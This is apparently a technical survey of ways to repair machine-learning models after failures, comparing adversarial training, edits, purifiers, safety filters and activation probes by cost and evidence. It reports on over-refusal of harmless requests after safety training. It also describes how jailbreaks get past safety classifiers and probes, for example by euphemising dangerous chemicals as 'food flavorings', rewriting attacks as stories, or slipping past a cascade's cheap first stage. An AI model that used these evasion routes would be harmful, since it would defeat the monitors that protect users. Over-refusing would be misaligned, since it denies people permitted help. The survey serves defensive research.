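Suppose another classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of inputs, and the classifier gets only 1% wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of that 5%. The attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak features. The classifier will again follow them at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer, so its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. By the same reasoning, a clean accuracy of 96% allows a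 robust accuracy of at most 76%. More training data can't raise these limits, because the conflict is in the inputs.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not be inevitable for real pictures, as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) summarises the argument that the two need not conflict if pictures of different classes are far enough apart, as they are in several image data sets. If two such pictures are always more than 2ε apart, changing each by at most ε can't make them identical, so some classifier could label all the altered pictures correctly. But this doesn't show how to train that classifier. Tsipras and colleagues accept that one may exist but still expect ordinary training to pick up fragile features.

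More data has narrowed the gap in practice. Early PGD training gave a clean accuracy of about 87% on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a record-setting network on 500 million samples and reached 93.68%. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and compute anyone adds. Part of that limit comes from the test, because some attacked pictures no longer clearly show the labelled object. The team showed three people the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong, and judged that 727 had this problem.

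Changes to training can also recover some clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training images that an attack a tenth of the usual size could push into another class. Attacking those images only weakly during training raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robust accuracy, so the usual procedure gives up some clean accuracy for little robustness. Weakening the attack on the other images, however, significantly reduced robustness.

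### Forgetting

A few hundred failures cover very little of what a model learned from its original data. Fine-tuning on them alone lowers the loss on those examples but doesn't penalise changes to the model's other answers. Failures are also risky training data because their loss is usually high, and *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) links the forgetting at each training step to how high the current loss is.

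The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use

L = L_new + λ L_replay

where L_replay measures how far the model's predictions on old text have moved from those it made before fine-tuning, and λ sets how much this matters. An owner without the original text can have the model write a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its training data, such as the title of a medical trial and the start of a Python program. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Replay with the model's own text almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge.

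Public text from another model's training data worked equally well with this penalty. Training on that text with ordinary next-word prediction instead made forgetting worse, perhaps because it gave the model a second new thing to learn. The delivery firm could try a similar penalty on changes in the classifier's answers to unlabelled photographs from its cameras.

Replay works less well on a small model that has already been trained on a lot of text. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, and found that it could then learn Spanish only by losing English. The same model trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without losing English. Adapters don't always prevent forgetting either. In a test with a 205-million-weight model, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

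*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of the forgetting to tokens that never occur in the new data. A language model scores each possible next token using a list of numbers for that token, and the lists for the missing tokens drift during training. A one-line change to the training program removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, without any old data. Correcting the lists after training recovered less than 5%, so the owner has to make the change before starting the repair.

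### Averaging old and new weights

Another cheap remedy leaves the training as it is. The owner fine-tunes the model on the failures, then averages the weights from before and after:

θ = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

Setting α to 0 gives the old model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Accuracy often stays high along the straight line between their weights because the fine-tuned network started out as the old one. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. An intermediate α can give most of the improvement with little of the damage.

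Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) introduced this as a repair method called PAINT in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. They applied it to CLIP on nine tasks that it did badly, including reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs. Accuracy on these tasks rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. They chose α using held-out pictures from both the new task and ImageNet. Replacing ImageNet with a different collection of ordinary pictures made little difference, which suggests that an owner who has lost the original data could still use the method.

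Ilharco and colleagues also used PAINT to repair a weakness in CLIP, which may label a cat as a dog if someone sticks a note reading "dog" on it. They fine-tuned CLIP on pictures with wrong class names added by a program, then tested it on 110 real photographs of objects with notes on them. Accuracy on the photographs rose by 41 points, while accuracy on ImageNet again fell by less than one point. The attacks were not adapted to the repaired model, and PAINT worked less well on smaller models and on ResNets.

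*Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) applies averaging to a language model that its developers had fine-tuned with LoRA to identify animal sounds. The model could give a species' common name or its scientific name, but it usually failed when asked for both. Setting α to about 0.7 raised its accuracy on that request from 6% to 45% on one data set and from 12% to 63% on another. With a LoRA adapter, averaging only requires multiplying the correction by α, so each layer computes Wx + αABx and the owner can try many values of α without retraining.

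Averaging has done less well in larger studies. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on legal text and found that moving the weights back towards the original reduced forgetting but also reduced the legal improvement. Averaging could be a particularly bad choice after removing a backdoor, because many backdoor repairs leave the weights close to the region where the trigger works, and averaging moves them back towards it. The owner should therefore measure both the accuracy and the attack success rate at the chosen α.

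### Repairing one attack at a time

Training against a new attack can also undo an earlier repair. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) simulates an owner who learns of four attacks one after another. A CIFAR-10 network was trained against picture changes of limited Euclidean length, then fine-tuned for ten epochs on each new attack in turn: warping the picture, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255, and shifting the colours. In the last column of the table, a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

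| Training so far | Clean | Euclidean | Warping | Per-pixel | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| Then warping only | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% |
| Then per-pixel only | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.74% |
| Then colour only | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
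| All rounds, mixing known attacks | 86.64% | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% |
| The same, with a penalty | 87.62% | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

Repairing the warping weakness lowered accuracy under the Euclidean attack by 24 points, and the next repair removed most of the protection against warping. After all three repairs, the network was hardly better against the four attacks together than it was at the start. Its accuracy on clean inputs was within a point of the original, so an ordinary test would not have revealed these losses.

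Including the earlier attacks in each repair prevented much of this. The penalty in the last row grows with the distance between the network's class scores for a clean picture and its attacked version. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference in loss between two attacks is limited by how far each can move these scores. The penalty worked best when applied from the first round of training, which the owner of a finished model can no longer do, but adding it only during fine-tuning also helped against most pairs of attacks.

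An owner can keep the programs that produce old attacks even after losing the training data. These experiments had all of CIFAR-10's training pictures, though, and a few hundred might protect less well. The danger also extends beyond known attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet-50 classifiers more robust to structural changes to a picture but not to changes of colour.

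### Damage from many edits

The small side effects of ROME edits can add up, because later edits change the same few matrices. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) made 20,877 factual edits to language models, one after another, with five methods. With the four older methods, scores on general language tasks fell to nearly zero, typically within 4,000 edits. The fifth method, which the paper introduces, kept most of the scores stable to the end.

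Other recent tests found limits in the same range for older methods. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that most of these methods failed catastrophically after 5,000 edits, and *HiEdit* (2026) found a sharp decline in general abilities after about as many. Both papers introduce methods that still worked after 10,000 edits.

The decline can be sudden. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), scores stayed stable for about the first ten of 20 rounds of editing and then collapsed. An owner who tests only the first few edits could therefore wrongly conclude that editing is safe. The paper attributes the collapse to damage in a few directions along which a weight matrix stretches its input most. General abilities depend on these directions.

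A company that edits its model once a week to fix a new jailbreak would make about 50 edits a year, far fewer than 4,000. But *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on the edited facts had already dropped sharply by 50 edits. By 250, accuracy with two fine-tuning methods had fallen to nearly zero on both versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes pictures and text. The fine-tuned models did much better on recent edits than on early ones, so new edits were erasing old ones.

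Planning the edits as a single batch may be safer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that sequential methods equivalent to batch editing preserved general abilities through 10,000 edits. Methods that only limit interference with earlier edits did better than older methods but could still deteriorate after a few thousand edits.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can make a language model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a frozen program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) warns that strengthening the training to stop more harmful requests can also increase these refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute this to the harmless words and phrasing that harmful training requests also contain. If the model sees these mostly alongside refusals, it learns to refuse when they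 appear elsewhere.

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain risky-looking language. One set, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, has 1,000 prompts chosen because widely used models tend to refuse them. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) used it to compare two repairs that had reduced the attack success rate to a similar level. The unrepaired model refused 53% of the harmless prompts. A model trained to reject undesirable descriptions of itself refused 66%, and one repaired with latent adversarial training refused 99%.

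These rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic. If 20 of every 1,000 questions to the customer assistant resembled the benchmark's prompts, the first repair would add about three wrong refusals and latent adversarial training about nine. That could still be too many if the refused customers were reporting stolen cards. Filters have the same problem, as Fable 5's false positives showed.

The usual remedies for over-refusal either train the model to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or adjust its activations when it answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that neither approach does much to explain why a model trained on correct labels refuses harmless requests. Until there is a better explanation, the model's owner will have to test for these refusals after each repair.

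### Repairs that later training undoes

Ordinary fine-tuning removed all the resistance of Chen and colleagues' robust image classifier. It can also undo a language model's safety training, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on school mathematics, film-review sentiment and programming, and attacks succeeded more often afterwards. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) raised the jailbreak success rate of models that take spoken input from single digits to as much as 87.12%. This figure is close to a worst case because the researchers selected harmless recordings for their similarity to harmful ones.

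*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations of why further training can undo a model's safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, so a small change that makes the model begin by agreeing can lead it to complete a harmful answer. Its effect may also depend on a small share of the weights, which later training can overwrite. And because a model learns far more from its original training text than from safety training, it may quickly return to its earlier behaviour.

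This creates a problem for suppliers who let customers fine-tune their models. The supplier can test the repaired model before delivery, but the customer then uses a fine-tuned version of it. A separate filter avoids this problem because fine-tuning the chat model doesn't change the filter's weights.

### A regression test without the original data

A regression test checks that what worked before a change still works after it. Familiar benchmarks are a poor substitute for one. When Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on legal data, its scores for knowledge and instruction following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, but a measure of how well its abilities held up in other languages fell by 16.4%. Their suite combines 28 benchmarks with about 19,300 examples. It covers what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, such as refusing or giving short answers, and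 how reliably it carries out instructions, including using tools and keeping track of a conversation.

Few small owners will run all of that, but they can compare the repaired model with the old one. Before the repair, the delivery firm could run its classifier on 5,000 unlabelled photographs and store the answers. If the repair changes 2% of them, staff need to check only 100 photographs to find out which changes were improvements. The company with the customer assistant could do the same with old questions, although it would have to compare the meaning of the answers instead of their exact wording.

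The owner should count individual changes as well as averages. A model can score 80% before and after a repair while losing a tenth of its correct answers' worth of questions, or 8% of the test, and gaining another 8% elsewhere. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong, then subtract the number that lucky guesses would explain. For questions with k options and accuracies of a before and b after, that share is

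(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

With four options and 80% accuracy both times, guessing explains about 1.3% of the questions, so most of the 8% is a real loss.

Rare but important inputs need their own test examples. The firm might have 4,000 photographs of speed-limit signs and 50 of stop signs, and the average accuracy over all of them would hardly change if the classifier began to miss stop signs. Even if the classifier gets all 50 right, its true error rate on stop signs could be nearly 6%. The assistant's test should include every language its customers use, some conversations of several turns, and questions about theft or fraud that the assistant should answer.

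The test also needs to include the failures and attacks that prompted each earlier repair, with the attacks recomputed on the new model. None of these examples should come from the data used to train the repair or to choose α, since the repaired model will tend to do well on that data. A supplier can give the whole test to customers who fine-tune the model, so they can run it on the version they use.

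## What each repair costs

A repair costs something once, when the owner makes it, and may also cost something on every query the model answers afterwards. Over the model's life, the total is

total = S + N × c

where S is the setup cost, N is the number of queries and c is the added cost of each query. Setup includes collecting data, training and testing.

Adversarial training with k attack steps multiplies the training computation by k + 1. This adds only to the one-time computation S, because the finished model runs as fast as the old one. Editing the weights directly or merging a LoRA adapter into them also leaves the running computation c unchanged. However, training a LoRA adapter against attacks took 7.1 hours in Wang and colleagues' tests, longer than training the whole network.

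Cleaning the input has the opposite pattern. An owner who puts a public diffusion model in front of a classifier trains nothing, so S is small, but must denoise every picture. Smoothing runs the model once on each copy of the input, which can mean 100 calls for a picture and nine for a prompt. Over a model's life, these repairs can use the most compute of all, because N keeps growing while S stays fixed.

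### A break-even example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an owner can either fine-tune a classifier for five hours on one graphics processor (GPU) or install a purifier that adds half a second of GPU time per picture. Fine-tuning takes 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 GPU-seconds. The purifier has used the same amount after

N = 18,000 / 0.5 = 36,000 pictures

and costs more from then on. A service that receives a thousand pictures a day gets there in 36 days, and one that receives a million a day gets there in 52 minutes. At a million a day, the purifier would keep about six GPUs busy around the clock. For DiffPure, which took about 17 seconds per ImageNet picture, the break-even point would be only about 1,050 pictures.

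Now suppose new attacks force the owner to repeat the fine-tuning every month, while the purifier needs no changes. The purifier then uses more GPU time than fine-tuning only if the service receives over 36,000 pictures a month, or about 1,200 a day. At 1,000 pictures a day, it uses 15,000 GPU-seconds a month, against 18,000 for fine-tuning, and its total stays lower for as long as the monthly repairs continue.

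Including the cost of testing raises that threshold much further. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and each test of a changed system costs $400 in staff time, twelve rounds of fine-tuning and testing cost $4,920 a year, of which only $120 is for computing. The owner tests the purifier only once, so it is the cheaper choice for up to about 45,000 pictures a day. Automating the regression test could therefore save this owner more than a faster training method would.

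Some repairs add a delay, which is hard to express in money. A purifier that takes two seconds per picture may be useless to the delivery firm at any price, because a vehicle going 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that time.

### Wrong answers and delay

A fuller account includes the harm a repair does to ordinary users and the cost of waiting for it:

total = R × (S + d × w) + N × (a + f × h)

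Here R is the number of times the owner makes the repair, d is the number of days each one takes, and w is the loss for each day of waiting. The added cost of a query is now a + f × h, where a is the added cost of computing, f is the share of queries on which the repair causes a new error, and h is the cost of one such error.

Counting the cost of errors can change which of two repairs is cheaper. In the SAFT tests, full adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 11 percentage points. Purifying a picture for half a second costs less than three hundredths of a cent at $2 an hour. The lost accuracy costs more than the purifier's computing if each extra mistake costs over a quarter of a cent. Purifiers cause mistakes too, so the owner has to measure f for both repairs.

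How much a filter's false positive harms the user depends on what happens next. When Claude Fable 5's filter flags a harmless request, a weaker model usually answers instead. But *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through harmless tasks while Anthropic was adjusting the safeguards.

For some users, f can be far higher than the average, as security workers found with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because of its safeguards. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A customer whose work resembles that benchmark can't estimate f from Anthropic's average over all sessions.

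The daily loss w while waiting for a repair is the expected damage if the owner keeps the faulty model running, or the lost service if the owner switches it off. Restoring access first to the users who need it most can reduce that loss. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the US government let some organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the export controls. Accepting more false positives can shorten the delay, as it did with Fable 5's first biology classifier.

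### How Anthropic made its filters cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter made of two language models, one that checks prompts and one that checks answers as the chat model writes them. Language models generate the filter's training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules for allowed and forbidden content. In automated tests, the chat model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the filter and 14% without it. But the filter increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals a day for a service with a million daily queries.

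Testing was a large part of the setup work. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimate that participants spent over 3,000 hours on it, and nobody found one. The prototype refused far more requests than the later version with the 0.38% figure, so the human tests and the published running overhead apply to different systems. Such tests may be getting faster. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that automated attacks on its biological-weapons classifiers had matched or beaten the best human submissions within two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

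Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first looked for ways past the original design. Some attackers got the chat model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that didn't receive the prompt. The team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to get past but needed 50% more compute.

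They recovered that cost, and much more, with a cascade. A cheap first stage screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share passed on, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

In the first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second, stronger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of this, so it was the obvious place to reduce compute.

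In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that works on activations the chat model has already computed. It takes almost no compute to run and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, so the average compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the stronger classifier.

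The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
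| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The table supports a similar figure, since 3.5% of the original system's 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage depends on the size of the protected model as well as the filter.

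The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic says the final system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first design, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop closer to a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of running the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. It counts every query the system would have refused, some of which may have been harmful, so the true false-positive rate could be lower.

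Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They took 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the others. If it had been as vulnerable as the first design, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using considerable effort and automated tools.

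### Probes as cheap detectors

A linear probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1:

pₜ = σ( v · hₜ + b )

Here hₜ is the list of activations at token t, and the weights v and the constant b are learned in training. For Gemma 3 27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

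The probe has to score an answer before the chat model finishes it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can start with the same harmless words even if only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards one half. To avoid this, the team gave more weight in the loss to tokens that already had high scores, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange adds little to the loss. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not block an answer.

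In an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with another kind of detector that reuses the chat model's computation. They retrained a copy of the chat model's last layer as a classifier, which shares all the earlier layers with the chat model. They trained both detectors on about 70,000 generated prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

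The retrained layer detected harmful prompts slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the chat model. A probe did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much. For the detectors themselves, the study gives illustrative figures of 4.25% of the chat model's compute for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probe, because the model's design is confidential. Using either one as the first stage of a cascade reduced the compute needed for a very large classifier more than tenfold, with no significant loss of performance.

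Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. Their human-written jailbreaks came from people who had attacked other models and knew nothing about these detectors. The researchers also warn that a cascade can create a new weak point, because an attacker who gets past the low-compute first stage never faces the stronger one.

Before Google DeepMind could use probes with its Gemini models, it had to make them work on very long prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks when they were buried in such prompts. A probe that used the highest weighted average over any ten tokens missed only 3%. This second probe was trained only on short prompts, and training on long ones was 22 times as expensive.

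They also built a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, classifies the uncertain ones. The cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final answer. The Gemini results are mixed on this point. On publicly known jailbreaks, the chosen probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Flash missed 8.7%. When another language model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

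### The cost on real hardware

A probe needs very little arithmetic, but it can still slow a service down. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this at Reflection AI with a 350,000-weight probe on Beam, a language model with 501 billion weights. The service ran on four GPUs, with 64 people using it at once, and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With the probe on one of the four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

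Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. But the owner pays for five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. Sharing the four GPUs is cheaper for an owner who can accept the longer wait, unless one extra GPU can serve several copies of the model.

Training the probe also required a large dataset of over a million labelled passages. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged about 5% of the harmless conversations in a difficult test set. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The probe also reduced the success rate of recorded jailbreaks from 8.27% to 0.56%, but this was a fixed test in which the attacker had received no feedback from the probe.

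The chat model can also check its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking for a safety assessment. The assessment reuses the stored computation for the conversation, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. On Fable 5, the assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because it comes after the answer, it is better suited to finding misuse for people to review than to blocking the first harmful answer.

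Probes require access to activations, so the owner of an open-weight model can add one, but a company that rents its chat model can't unless the supplier offers it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, and similarly combined its probes with monitors that need more compute.

### The five views compared

The figures in the next table come from different models, faults and hardware, so they show roughly what each repair requires but can't be used to rank the repairs.

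| View | Data needed | Access to weights | One-off cost | Added cost per query | Time to deploy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on attacks | Usually tens of thousands of pictures or more | All weights | About 2 hours for a small CIFAR-10 network; 32 hours to fine-tune on ImageNet | No extra computing | No comparable figure | Best record against adaptive attacks on images, with many attacks still succeeding |
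| Train a small add-on | About 400 pictures for some resistance; 1,079 examples for a prefix | Needed, at least to compute gradients | 1.7 processor-hours for a prefix, without its teacher; 7.1 hours for LoRA on CIFAR-10 | None for a merged adapter; 2.5% for a prefix; 24% for separate adapters | No comparable figure | Some adaptive tests on images; mostly fixed attacks elsewhere |
| Edit only the fault | One to 1,000 failures, sometimes with correct examples | Needed | 2 to 9 minutes for one layer of SqueezeNet | None for a direct edit; no comparable figure for added patches | No comparable figure | Proof for listed inputs; little protection against new attacks |
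| Clean the input | None, if a public denoiser suits the pictures | Not needed | Little, with a public denoiser | 0.15 seconds for 100 noisy copies; about 17 seconds for DiffPure | No comparable figure | Proof for very small changes; several purifiers did much worse in re-tests |
| Filter new attacks | One to 30 examples, plus generated variants | Not needed for a separate filter; activations needed for a probe | About 2 hours of staff time per update at Sangfor; no comparable computing figure | About 1% to 24% more computing | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor | One system withstood most of 1,736 hours of attacks; adaptive attacks beat most fixed filters |

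The largest gap in the evidence is how long each repair takes to deploy. Training time is a poor substitute because it leaves out the time spent finding examples, testing the repair and releasing it to users.
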